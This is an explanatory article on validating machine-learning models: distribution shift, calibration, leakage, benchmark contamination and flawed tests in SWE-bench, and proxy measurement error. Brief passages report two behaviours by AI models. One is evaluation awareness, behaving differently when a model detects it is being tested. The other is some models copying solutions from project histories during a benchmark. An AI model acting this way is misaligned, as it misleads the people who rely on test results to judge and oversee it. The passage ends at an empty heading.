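# Validating machine-learning models on proxy inputs, drifting data and cases outside the training population

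## The inference from a test score to performance in use

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer fits to recorded examples. It turns an input, such as a patient's blood results, into a prediction, such as the chance that the patient dies within a month. Before anyone relies on a model, its developers usually test it on examples they didn't use to fit it and report how often it was right. Validation, in the broad sense, means finding out whether that figure will hold where people intend to use the model, such as in another hospital, in a later year, or in a clinic with a cheaper instrument.

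### Training, validation and test data

Developers commonly divide their examples into training, validation and test data. They fit the model on the training data and use the validation data to compare versions of it and choose settings that fitting doesn't determine, such as how complex the model may be. They don't use the test data until the end, and the model's result on it is the held-out test score. External validation, despite the similar name, means testing the finished model on independently collected data from another site or population.

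Error on the training data makes a model look better than it is, because fitting selects a rule that does well on those examples, including their accidental patterns. Picking the version with the best validation score has the same effect on a smaller scale. The test data avoid this bias only if nobody used them to make any choice about the model. LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, teaching material from a French computing laboratory, compares this independence to a warranty that a developer voids by tuning on the test sample.

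The reasoning behind the warranty is short. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set it out with two quantities. One is the average loss of a model f over the n test cases,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is the input, yᵢ the true label, and the loss ℓ can be as simple as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The other is the expected error R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over the whole distribution that the examples came from. That distribution is the source; the distribution of cases on which people will use the model is the target. If each test case is a random draw from the source and had no part in building f, its loss has expectation R(f), and so does the average of n such losses. One test sample may be kind to the model and another harsh, but there is no lean in either direction, which is all that "unbiased" means.

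A random split of one data set gives developers draws of this kind. It also makes the test data resemble the training data in every respect, including its faults. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that an artefact in the data appears in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by exploiting it.

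A test score depends partly on chance, and its standard error measures how much it is likely to vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside every test score. For a proportion a on n cases, it is √(a(1 − a)/n). Suppose a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays classifies 920 of 1,000 test images correctly. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08/1,000), or 0.0086, and 1.96 standard errors either way give a 95% interval of 92% plus or minus about 1.7 points.

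The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Several images of one patient are not independent, nor are several questions about one passage of text. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, Miller found that allowing for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The formula is also unreliable on small tests. If a model gets 50 out of 50 right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though the model's true accuracy is still uncertain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

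Even a sound interval describes accuracy only on the source population. Suppose the X-ray model is right on 97% of outpatients and 72% of emergency patients, and the test set held four outpatients for every emergency patient. Its test accuracy is then 92%. In a hospital where half the patients are emergencies, its accuracy is 84.5%, far outside the interval. Testing on a million more images from the source would only narrow the interval around 92%.

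### Five premises

To get from the test score to performance in use, one has to assume the following.

1. Independence and correctness: the test data did not shape the model, and its labels are right.
2. Measurement: inputs and labels mean in use what they meant in the test.
3. Population: new cases come from the population that the test sampled.
4. Stability: the relation between input and outcome persists.
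5. Conduct: users ask of the system what the testers asked of it, and it behaves the same way.

Only the first of these premises is about the test itself, and it usually fails because of defects in public benchmarks. It supports the inference only as far as the source. Freiesleben and Zezulka list further conditions for inferences beyond the source, and a researcher has to defend more of them as the conclusion becomes more ambitious.

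Medicine has the longest experience with three reasons a test score may not predict performance in use: patient populations differ between hospitals, measurement procedures differ, and both change over time. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) conclude from these that a favourable external validation shows how a model performed in one setting at one time, and that no number of such validations guarantees its performance at the next hospital. That seems logically right, though, as they grant, a model that has held up in tens of varied places has earned more trust than one that has held up in a single place.

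The fifth premise is rarely in doubt for a formula that returns the same risk whenever a nurse enters the same numbers, provided the nurse uses it at the stage of care for which the developers tested it. It matters a great deal for large language models, which produce text in reply to a written prompt. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises tests of such models for "sterile" exchanges of one prompt and one response that do not reflect real workflows. A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, whether or not its output says so. This is called evaluation awareness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, grades the validity of studies partly on whether they checked for it.

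Good evidence for each premise may still not support the conclusion. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) gives the example of one study that tests a bare language model on exam questions and another that tests lawyers' memos after human review. Both can be sound, but the second can't build on the first because they test different things. Reynolds also describes a real case in which vendors advertised legal-research software as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported answers) because of how they had built it. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

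If a premise of this inference is false, the test score is no longer evidence of how the model will perform in use. The model could do better or worse than its score.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between source and target. To sort the kinds, write p(x, y) for the probability of meeting input x together with outcome y, and factorise it in the two possible ways:

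p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

Here p(x) is how common an input is, and p(y|x) is the chance of an outcome given that input; p(y) is how common the outcome is, and p(x|y) is the chance of an input among cases with that outcome. The kinds of shift differ in which of these factors stays fixed.

In an invented example, a hospital bases its risk score on one blood test, which is either raised or normal. Of 1,000 past patients, 200 had a raised test and 80 of those died within a month; 800 had a normal test and 20 of those died. The score therefore assigns a 40% risk of death to patients with a raised test and 2.5% to those with a normal one. At a second hospital, only 40 patients in 1,000 die within a month instead of 100, and three quite different changes could produce that lower death rate.

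| | Raised tests per 1,000 | Deaths per 1,000 | Death rate, raised test | Death rate, normal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 200 | 100 | 40% | 2.5% |
| Covariate shift | 40 | 40 | 40% | 2.5% |
| Label shift | 160 | 40 | 20% | 1.0% |
| Concept shift | 200 | 40 | 10% | 2.5% |

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. The second hospital admits healthier people, few of whom have a raised test result, but a raised result indicates the same danger as before, so the risks the score predicts remain correct.

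In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Deaths are now rarer, but 80% of those who die still have a raised test, as do 13% of those who survive. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) must then change, and the score is now at least twice the true risk. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) stresses that p(y|x) changes, because it is easy to assume that a raised test still means the same risk.

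In concept shift, p(y|x) changes directly, for instance because a new treatment saves most patients with a raised test. González and colleagues use the term only for cases in which p(x|y) also changes, which distinguishes it from label shift. The concept-shift hospital has as many raised tests as the source, so nobody could detect the change from the inputs alone.

The kind of shift to expect depends partly on whether the label causes the inputs or the inputs cause the label. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) contrasts diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms, with credit scoring, where the borrower's behaviour determines the label. If an infection raises a blood marker and the infection becomes rarer, label shift is the natural guess. A death next month cannot raise a blood test result today, so the label-shift row is the least likely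 of the three for the invented score.

Covariate shift is the mildest of these changes only if the source distribution's support, the set of inputs that can occur under it, includes every input that can occur in the target. A score fitted to adults has no basis for its output on a child, even if the true p(y|x) for children never changes. Inputs that are rare in the source are nearly as bad, because the model's estimate for them is based on only a few cases.

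Real changes do not always fit one row. González and colleagues give a partly damaged sensor as an example of covariate shift, but that holds only if a given reading still carries the same risk. If a blood analyser begins to read high, it will report raised levels in some normal patients, and the death rate among patients with "raised" levels will fall although nobody's health has changed. The measurement fault therefore appears in the records as a change in p(y|x).

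### Proxy inputs, out-of-population cases and drift

People often run together three different troubles that a model can have with its inputs.

A proxy input stands in for a quantity that the model's users care about but do not measure directly. Suppose the hospital wants to know how frail patients are and records their number of earlier admissions instead. Two equally frail patients may differ on that count because one of them lives far from any hospital. This is so for the hospital's own patients, in the very month the developers collected the data, so there need be no new population and no passage of time. The held-out score need not suffer either: the model learned how deaths go with admissions, and the test asks for just that. Trouble comes when someone reads the count as frailty, or when the link between the two differs in the target. (A proxy label is the same thing on the outcome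 side. Mukundan and colleagues cite health spending that stood in for health need although access to care was unequal.)

An out-of-population case comes from a group, place or setting that the training data did not sample. For example, developers may use data from one city to build a score based only on a patient's age, and a patient from a distant region may arrive on the day the score goes into service. That patient is outside the training population even though no time has passed for the data to drift and, if age is what the users want to know, the input is not a proxy.

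Drift is distribution shift that happens over time in a system already in use. For example, if a new treatment halves deaths among old patients, the age-only score becomes inaccurate, even though the city and hospital are the same and every patient still belongs to the population that the developers sampled.

A case from outside the training population can have ordinary input values. The invented blood test has only two values, both common in the source, so no patient's result would be unusual there. The same thing happens less obviously with more inputs. A sixty-year-old from the distant region can have typical values for every recorded feature but differ in something nobody recorded, such as an untreated infection common where she lives. Mukundan and colleagues make the same point about job applicants. Conversely, a typing error that gives a local patient an age of 640 makes the input out-of-distribution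 (OOD), meaning improbable or impossible under the source, even though the patient comes from the right population.

The label in the table that applies to a shift depends on the model's inputs as well as on the world. If the two regions differ only in how common the infection is, and risk given both infection and age is the same everywhere, the difference is covariate shift for a model that uses both features. It is not covariate shift for a model that uses age alone, because risk at a given age differs between the regions. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) formally examines whether covariate shift still holds when the inputs carry less information.

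### Discrimination and calibration

So far, "performance" has meant the share of right answers, but a risk score has two other qualities, discrimination and calibration, and it can be good on one and poor on the other. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases. Researchers usually measure it by the AUC, also called the c-statistic, which is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% has the event. The simplest check compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. A more detailed check is the calibration slope, which should be 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme.

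At the invented source hospital the AUC is 0.83. Under label shift it stays at 0.83, because the AUC depends only on the distribution of inputs among patients who die and among those who survive, and neither has changed. The predicted risks, however, are at least twice the true ones. Under covariate shift the predicted risks are exactly right, but the AUC drops to 0.69 because nearly all patients there have a normal test, so the score cannot rank most of them against each other. Van Calster and colleagues describe the same effect in real cohorts. In the concept-shift hospital the predicted risks are wrong and the AUC falls to 0.66.

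In practice, a model's discrimination often holds while its calibration fails. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In the data that Van Calster and colleagues cite, on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk in 2001 was 5.6%, while observed mortality was 4.1%. By 2011 the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and observed mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 over the period, with no steady decline. Discrimination can even improve as calibration worsens. *Predicting outcomes after blunt chest wall trauma* reports that when researchers tested a chest-injury score at seven further hospitals, its AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.96 but its predicted risks fitted less well than before.

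When doctors use a risk threshold to decide whom to treat, a poorly calibrated score can lead them to treat too many patients or too few. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British scores for ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, validated on two million patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. The NICE version of the Framingham score overestimated risk, but anyone choosing by AUC would have picked it because its AUC was 0.776. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the Framingham score would select 206.

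Many validation studies don't report calibration, so readers can't tell whether a model's predicted risks match the observed rates. Hospitals use early warning scores to spot patients whose condition is worsening. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* found that 82% of external validations of these scores reported a measure of discrimination and 18% reported an assessment of calibration.

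## Limits of held-out benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, usually public, on which many developers report scores so that others can compare their models. Researchers who have checked published results and popular benchmarks have often found that the test data had helped to shape the model or that the labels were wrong.

### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when a model's development uses information that won't be available for new cases. The simplest form is duplication between the training and test sets. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 X-rays in a test set also appear in the training data. A model might classify 99% of those correctly, because it was trained on them, and 80% of the other 800. Its test score would then be 83.8%, which overstates its 80% accuracy on new patients from the same hospital.

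Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that had looked for errors in the use of machine learning across 17 scientific fields. All 22 reported leakage, and together they found errors in 294 studies. Kapoor and Narayanan treat that number as a lower bound. Fields have different names for the same mistake, which makes it hard to search for, and most reviewers read only the articles, not the code. The number also doesn't show how common these errors are, since the 22 papers are not a sample of science as a whole.

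"Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science" distinguishes eight types of leakage, four of which come from failing to keep the test data separate from the training data. Some researchers have no separate test data at all. Others fill in missing values or choose features using the whole data set before they split it, so the test cases influence the model. Splitting too late also often lets duplicates in. If a researcher copies the rare cases to balance the data and then splits it, copies of one patient's record can end up in both the training and test data.

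A fifth type is a feature that nobody could legitimately use at the time of prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it, but a doctor who knows about the drugs doesn't need the prediction.

The remaining types arise when the test cases differ from the cases that the claim is about. A random split of records from 2015 to 2020 puts some records from 2020 in the training data and some from 2015 in the test data, so the model predicts earlier outcomes using later data, which no user can do. Cases can also depend on each other, as in a study of gene mutations that had tissue images from the same patients in both the training and test data, although its claim was about new patients. Researchers may also choose the test cases in a biased way. One study of autism left out the borderline cases, which are often the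 hardest to diagnose. Biased selection violates the population premise rather than independence, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier writers did not count it as leakage.

They also measured the effect of leakage on civil war prediction, using the 12 papers they found that tested their models on separate data and shared complete data and code. Four contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Correcting the leakage eliminated the complex models' advantage in three of these papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth. Leakage had raised the simple models' scores too, but it raised the complex models' scores more because they were more flexible, which distorted the comparison.

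Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors answer 21 questions about their data and features. They report that the answers would have exposed the errors in all four papers. But readers can't verify such answers unless the authors also share their data and code.

Developers train large language models on text and code from the web, which also hosts public benchmarks. Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into the training data. One well-studied case is SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's 2024 set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a fault and the code before the repair, and must write a patch to fix the fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

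OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, all three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem's wording. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identifier to produce the text-matching rule that the repair had introduced, along with the line numbers. This is good evidence that all three models were trained on some of the problems. The test doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores, although OpenAI also reports signs that models succeed more often on problems they have seen.

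Models can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### Repeated use of one test set

Researchers can adapt their models to a test set without training on it by trying many versions and publishing the one that scores best. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and a laboratory tests each of them on the same 1,000 cases. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 2.5 standard errors too high on average, so the laboratory will publish a score of roughly 83% for a model whose true accuracy is 80%.

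By the late 2010s there was reason to fear that this had happened to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) made a first check with new images and found that accuracy dropped by 4 to 10 percentage points. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to both collections, using new test sets built to match the old ones as closely as possible.

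For their new CIFAR-10 test set, Recht and colleagues took 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original images came from, and matched the keywords within each class to the original. Two of the researchers labelled the images, whereas the makers of CIFAR-10 had paid students to do it. For ImageNet, the team returned to the photo-sharing site Flickr and considered only photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, picked out the images that showed each class, following instructions close to the original ones. The team then sampled 10,000 images.

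Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance could account for about one point.

To look for the cause, they split the difference between a model's error on the old test set S and its error on the new set S′ into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

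Here D and D′ are the distributions from which the old and new images came. The first bracket is the effect of adapting models to S, the second is the difference between the two distributions, and the third is sampling error, which was too small to matter. For a single model there is no way to tell the first two apart. Across many models, though, they should leave different traces. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test set, the newer models, which came after more rounds of tuning, should have lost the most on new images. They lost the least. On ImageNet the accuracies lay close to the line

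new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

in percentage points. A model that scored 70% on the old set would score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. The order of the models hardly changed, and the gaps between them grew slightly. On CIFAR-10 the slope was steeper, at 1.69. (Later researchers found similar lines under other shifts and named the pattern accuracy on the line.)

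Recht and colleagues therefore attributed most of the drop to small differences between the old and new data. They supported this with three versions of the new ImageNet set, drawn from the same pool of photographs and correctly labeled. The versions differed in the share of workers who had agreed that an image showed its class. In the version where an average of 73% of workers had selected each image, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set. It was 3.2 points lower at 85% and 2.1 points higher at 93%. This detail of data cleaning changed accuracy by about 14 points, but it can't explain the whole drop, because workers selected images from the original set 71% of the time, almost the same rate as in the version on which the models did worst.

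The experiment does not fully rule out harm from test-set reuse. Recht and colleagues concede that the pattern would look the same if reuse had inflated every model's score equally. They suggest that reuse may have done little harm because the models were too similar for one to be much luckier than the rest, and they note that many of the CIFAR-10 models made the same mistakes. Reuse of small private test sets warrants more caution. A hospital that compares 100 models on 200 patients measures each model's score with a standard error more than twice that of the laboratory with 1,000 cases.

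### Wrong or unfair labels

A programming benchmark uses software tests instead of labels to judge whether a patch is correct. These tests can reject correct patches, which lowers scores, or accept wrong ones, which raises them. SWE-bench contains both errors. The programmers who made the original repairs wrote its tests to check their own repairs, not every other patch that might solve the problem.

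OpenAI had tried to remove unfair problems when it made the Verified set. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. For the audit it published in February 2026, at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems from the 500. OpenAI reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One set of tests required a function named get_annotation, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests required work beyond what the description asked for. For example, one original repair had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

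The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests are probably more common among these than in the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is still a large number near the top of the leaderboard, where the best score of 80.9% left fewer than 100 problems unsolved.

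Unfair tests also increase the effect of contamination on scores, because a model that has seen the answer can pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced that parameter.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found less evidence of unfair rejection. It asked maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 31 patches that had failed the tests, and they found valid patches for only 1 of the 27 problems involved. Both results can be right because OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct patch, while METR counted correct patches that the tests had rejected. A patch that fails an unfair test may also be bad for other reasons.

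The tests also let many wrong patches through. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the 500 problems. It used language models to write additional tests, first for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran, and then to catch model-written patches that looked right and still passed but were wrong. The 30 leading agents (systems in which a language model works on the code) had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. On one problem, 25 patches that failed to convert a password to text had passed because the original tests tried only passwords that were already text.

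Language models wrote the new tests, so some of these may also be unfair. Yu and colleagues included a step to loosen tests that rejected correct alternatives, and the reliability of the 19.78% figure depends on how well that step worked. An earlier attempt, *UTBoost* (2025), found only 169 wrong patches among those that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, but according to Yu and colleagues it strengthened the tests for just 10 of the 500 problems.

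Harder problems do not guarantee better tests. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but Yu and colleagues found weak tests about as often in Pro as in Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, retracts the recommendation. An automated review had judged 27.4% of Pro's 731 public problems to be broken, and human engineers put the share at 34.1%. Scores on the public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

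### Tasks that do not represent the ability named

Even when test data are separate from the training data and correctly labeled, a score measures only performance on the tasks in the test. People usually want to conclude something broader, such as that a model can reason or do a programmer's job. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a conclusion about the ability the test is meant to measure.

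Brand and Denain, of the research institute Epoch AI, point out that SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of simple repairs in familiar open-source projects. The benchmark also scores patches by running tests, whereas a real project accepts a patch only if a maintainer approves it. To measure the difference, METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches by five language models, without telling them whether a person or a machine had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of these, so METR scaled its results to allow for their strictness. After scaling, the models' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below their benchmark score. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and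 some did not solve the problem. METR adds that the models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a patch after criticism, so the gap may reflect the test conditions more than what the models could do with feedback.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers design benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. Keyword searches, automatic screening and manual screening narrowed these to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed these articles, answering the same list of questions for each.

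Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Questions were often chosen for convenience, with 12.3% of benchmarks taking all of them from readily available data sets and another 27.0% taking some. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability.

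These percentages involve judgement. When two experts reviewed the same article, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also covers only academic benchmarks up to 2024. Neither limitation could raise the 16.0% to a majority, and missing error bars are among the easier items to count.

Kearns, one of the reviewers, has also tried to quantify construct validity. Psychologists infer an ability they can't observe from how scores on many tests rise and fall together. When researchers apply this method to language models, a single factor dominates, and it mostly reflects model size. Computer scientists use formulas called scaling laws to predict performance from size, but these don't account for measurement error in the benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis that appeared online in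 2026, combines the two approaches. In its model, size influences a few underlying abilities, which produce the benchmark scores with some error.

He fitted it to results from a public leaderboard. It described the scores more economically than the psychologists' method did, and it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach. This is evidence that the estimated abilities are more than quirks of particular benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about practical use, because the predicted scores are themselves benchmark scores. Connecting them to practical work requires a comparison with practice like METR's or, for medical question-answering, trials with real users.

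### Underspecification

A benchmark could be free of all these defects and still fail to distinguish a model that will work elsewhere from one that won't. At a hypothetical hospital, every patient with pneumonia has a shadow on the X-ray. These patients are also too ill to stand, so staff use a portable machine, which prints a small mark on the image. No other patient's X-ray has the shadow or the mark. One model detects pneumonia by the shadow and another by the mark. They give the same answer for every patient, so their held-out scores would be the same no matter how many of this hospital's images were in the test set. At a second hospital, which uses the portable machine for everyone, the model that uses the mark would diagnose pneumonia in every patient.

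In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but rely on different features of the input. To show that this happens in practice, they trained copies of the same model that differed only in the random seed, which determines such things as the model's starting values. The copies had almost the same held-out accuracy but differed much more on stress tests, which are sets of cases chosen to probe a particular weakness, such as distorted photographs or images of the eye from a type of camera missing from the training data.

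This problem differs from test-set reuse because it can occur even if nobody has looked at the test data. To choose between the copies, developers need information from outside the source. They have to decide which differences matter in use and test for those. A stress-test result applies only to the copy tested, so developers should repeat the test if they retrain the model, even on the same data.

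METR's study is a looser example. On its 95 problems, Claude Opus 4 produced 60 patches that passed the automated tests and GPT-5 produced 61. But METR concluded from the maintainers' reviews that GPT-5 was substantially weaker in code quality than Anthropic's Claude models. Although these models differ in much more than a random seed, anyone who saw only the test results would have thought them equally good. Language models can also differ in evaluation awareness, which a score on a recognisable test will not show.

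### When benchmarks rank models correctly

One defense of benchmarks is that people mostly use them to compare models, and a comparison can be right even if every score is too high. METR says its own results are no reason to stop using benchmarks this way. The best evidence for this defense is the re-collection of ImageNet, in which every model lost more than ten points but the ranking barely changed.

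That result came from models whose original scores ranged from 21% to 83%. The ranking is much less reliable among models that score nearly the same. The best model on the old ImageNet set, at 82.9%, came third on the new one, and the model in fourth place, at 82.5%, came first. On SWE-bench Verified, the five leading agents in the study by Yu and colleagues were within 2.4 points of each other, or 12 problems out of 500, and the standard error of each score was about 1.8 points. With the stronger tests, the leader fell to fifth place and the runner-up came first. Even the much smaller correction in *UTBoost* changed 11 of 45 positions.

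Scores this close together are now common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks. In 29 of them, saturation was high or very high, meaning the top models' scores were too close to tell the models apart reliably.

Rankings are also more reliable when a defect affects all the models about equally. In the civil-war studies, leakage helped the complex models more than the simple ones. Contamination could similarly distort a ranking of language models if one developer's training data contained the answers and another's did not. The new ImageNet test set was built to imitate the old one, so the stable ranking there does not show that the same model would be best on, say, medical images.

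A correct ranking of classifiers is enough for someone who will use the best one whatever its error rate, but not for someone deciding whether any of them is good enough to use. The best classifier on the old ImageNet set made 17 errors per hundred images there and 28 per hundred on the new images.

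## Proxy inputs as measurement error

Developers might build a model using weights measured by nurses, and a clinic might then use it with weights reported by patients. Even if the patients and the illness are the same, the weight field now measures something slightly different. Statisticians treat such differences as measurement error and use equations to determine which kinds harm a model and how.

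### Random, systematic and differential error

Let X be the quantity of interest, such as weight on a scale, and W the proxy that the model receives, such as reported weight. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, link the two by

W = ψ + θX + ε,

where ε is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The constant ψ shifts every value by the same amount, and θ is the change in W when X changes by one unit. X need not be the perfect truth, which clinics can rarely measure. It is enough that X is the more precise of the two measurements.

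Error is random if ψ is 0 and θ is 1, so that W is right on average but scatters, as repeated readings from one scale do. Otherwise it is systematic. A glucose meter from a new manufacturer may read too high by a constant amount, which changes ψ. Heavy people may understate their weight by more than light people do, which puts θ below 1.

Error is differential if ψ, θ or σ differs between cases (people who have the outcome) and non-cases. Patients asked about earlier symptoms after a heart attack, for example, may search their memories harder than healthy people do. A model can also cause differential error. Once doctors know that a score depends on weight, they may weigh the patients who worry them and only ask the others what they weigh.

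If X is normally distributed among cases and among non-cases, the AUC of a model with W as its only input is approximately

AUC = Φ( [(ψ₁ + θ₁x̄₁) − (ψ₀ + θ₀x̄₀)] / √(θ₁²s₁² + σ₁² + θ₀²s₀² + σ₀²) ).

The subscript 1 marks cases and 0 marks non-cases. In each group, x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of X, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The numerator is the distance between the two groups on the proxy, and the denominator measures the spread within them.

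Random error adds to the spread and so lowers the AUC. A shift that is the same for everyone cancels out of the numerator. A θ below 1 shrinks the distance and the spread in proportion, so by itself it does not change the AUC. It does make any random error lower the AUC more, because the differences between patients shrink and the error does not. Differential error can move the AUC in either direction. If cases exaggerate and non-cases do not, the groups move apart and the AUC rises, although the proxy contains no more information about X.

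### A worked example

Suppose X has mean 1 among cases and 0 among non-cases, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and half of all patients are cases. The AUC is Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. The log-odds of being a case are x − 0.5, so a patient with X = 2.5 has log-odds of 2, or a risk of 88%.

Adding random error with a standard deviation of 1 to X doubles the variance within each group and lowers the AUC to Φ(1/√4), or 0.69. The log-odds given W are (w − 0.5)/2, so a proxy value of 2.5 means a risk of only 73%. Some patients reach 2.5 because their X is high and others because the error is large, so a high W is weaker evidence than an equally high X.

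A model fitted to W learns this weaker relation. When W is 2.5, it correctly predicts a risk of 73%, whereas a model fitted to X but given W predicts 88%. Both models have an AUC of 0.69, but the second has a calibration slope of 0.5 because its predicted log-odds are all twice as far from zero as they should be. Its average predicted risk is still 50%, so comparing that average with the overall event rate would not reveal the fault.

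| Model fitted to | Input in use | AUC | Calibration slope | Predicted risk at input 2.5 | Correct risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 0.76 | 1 | 88% | 88% |
| W | W | 0.69 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| X | W | 0.69 | 0.5 | 88% | 73% |
| W | X | 0.76 | 2 | 73% | 88% |
| X | X + 0.5 | 0.76 | 1 | 88% | 82% |

The fourth row applies to a clinic that buys a better instrument after the developers fitted the model. The model ranks patients better than it did in development, but its predictions are too close to the average.

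In the last row, the instrument reads 0.5 too high for every patient. The AUC and the slope are unaffected, but a patient whose true risk is 50% gets a prediction of 62%, and the average predicted risk rises to about 60%. If the size of the shift is known, subtracting it would restore calibration. In the third row, halving the log-odds would also restore calibration, but no adjustment to the predictions would recover the lost discrimination.

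A proxy that is equally poor in development and in use reduces only the model's discrimination. If its error changes between the two, calibration suffers as well. Earlier statistical work had concluded that measurement error leaves calibration intact, but Luijken and colleagues explain that this holds when researchers fit and check the model on the same proxy W. They call a change of measurement between settings "predictor measurement heterogeneity".

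In *Predicting with Proxies*, Bastani (2018) found that medical coders at several healthcare providers recorded obesity diagnoses at very different rates, even where patients had similar body mass indices (weight divided by the square of height). A missing code is evidence that a patient is not obese where coders record nearly every case, but very weak evidence where they seldom record the diagnosis. A model trained at the first kind of hospital would therefore give missing codes too much weight at the second.

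### Simulated changes of measurement

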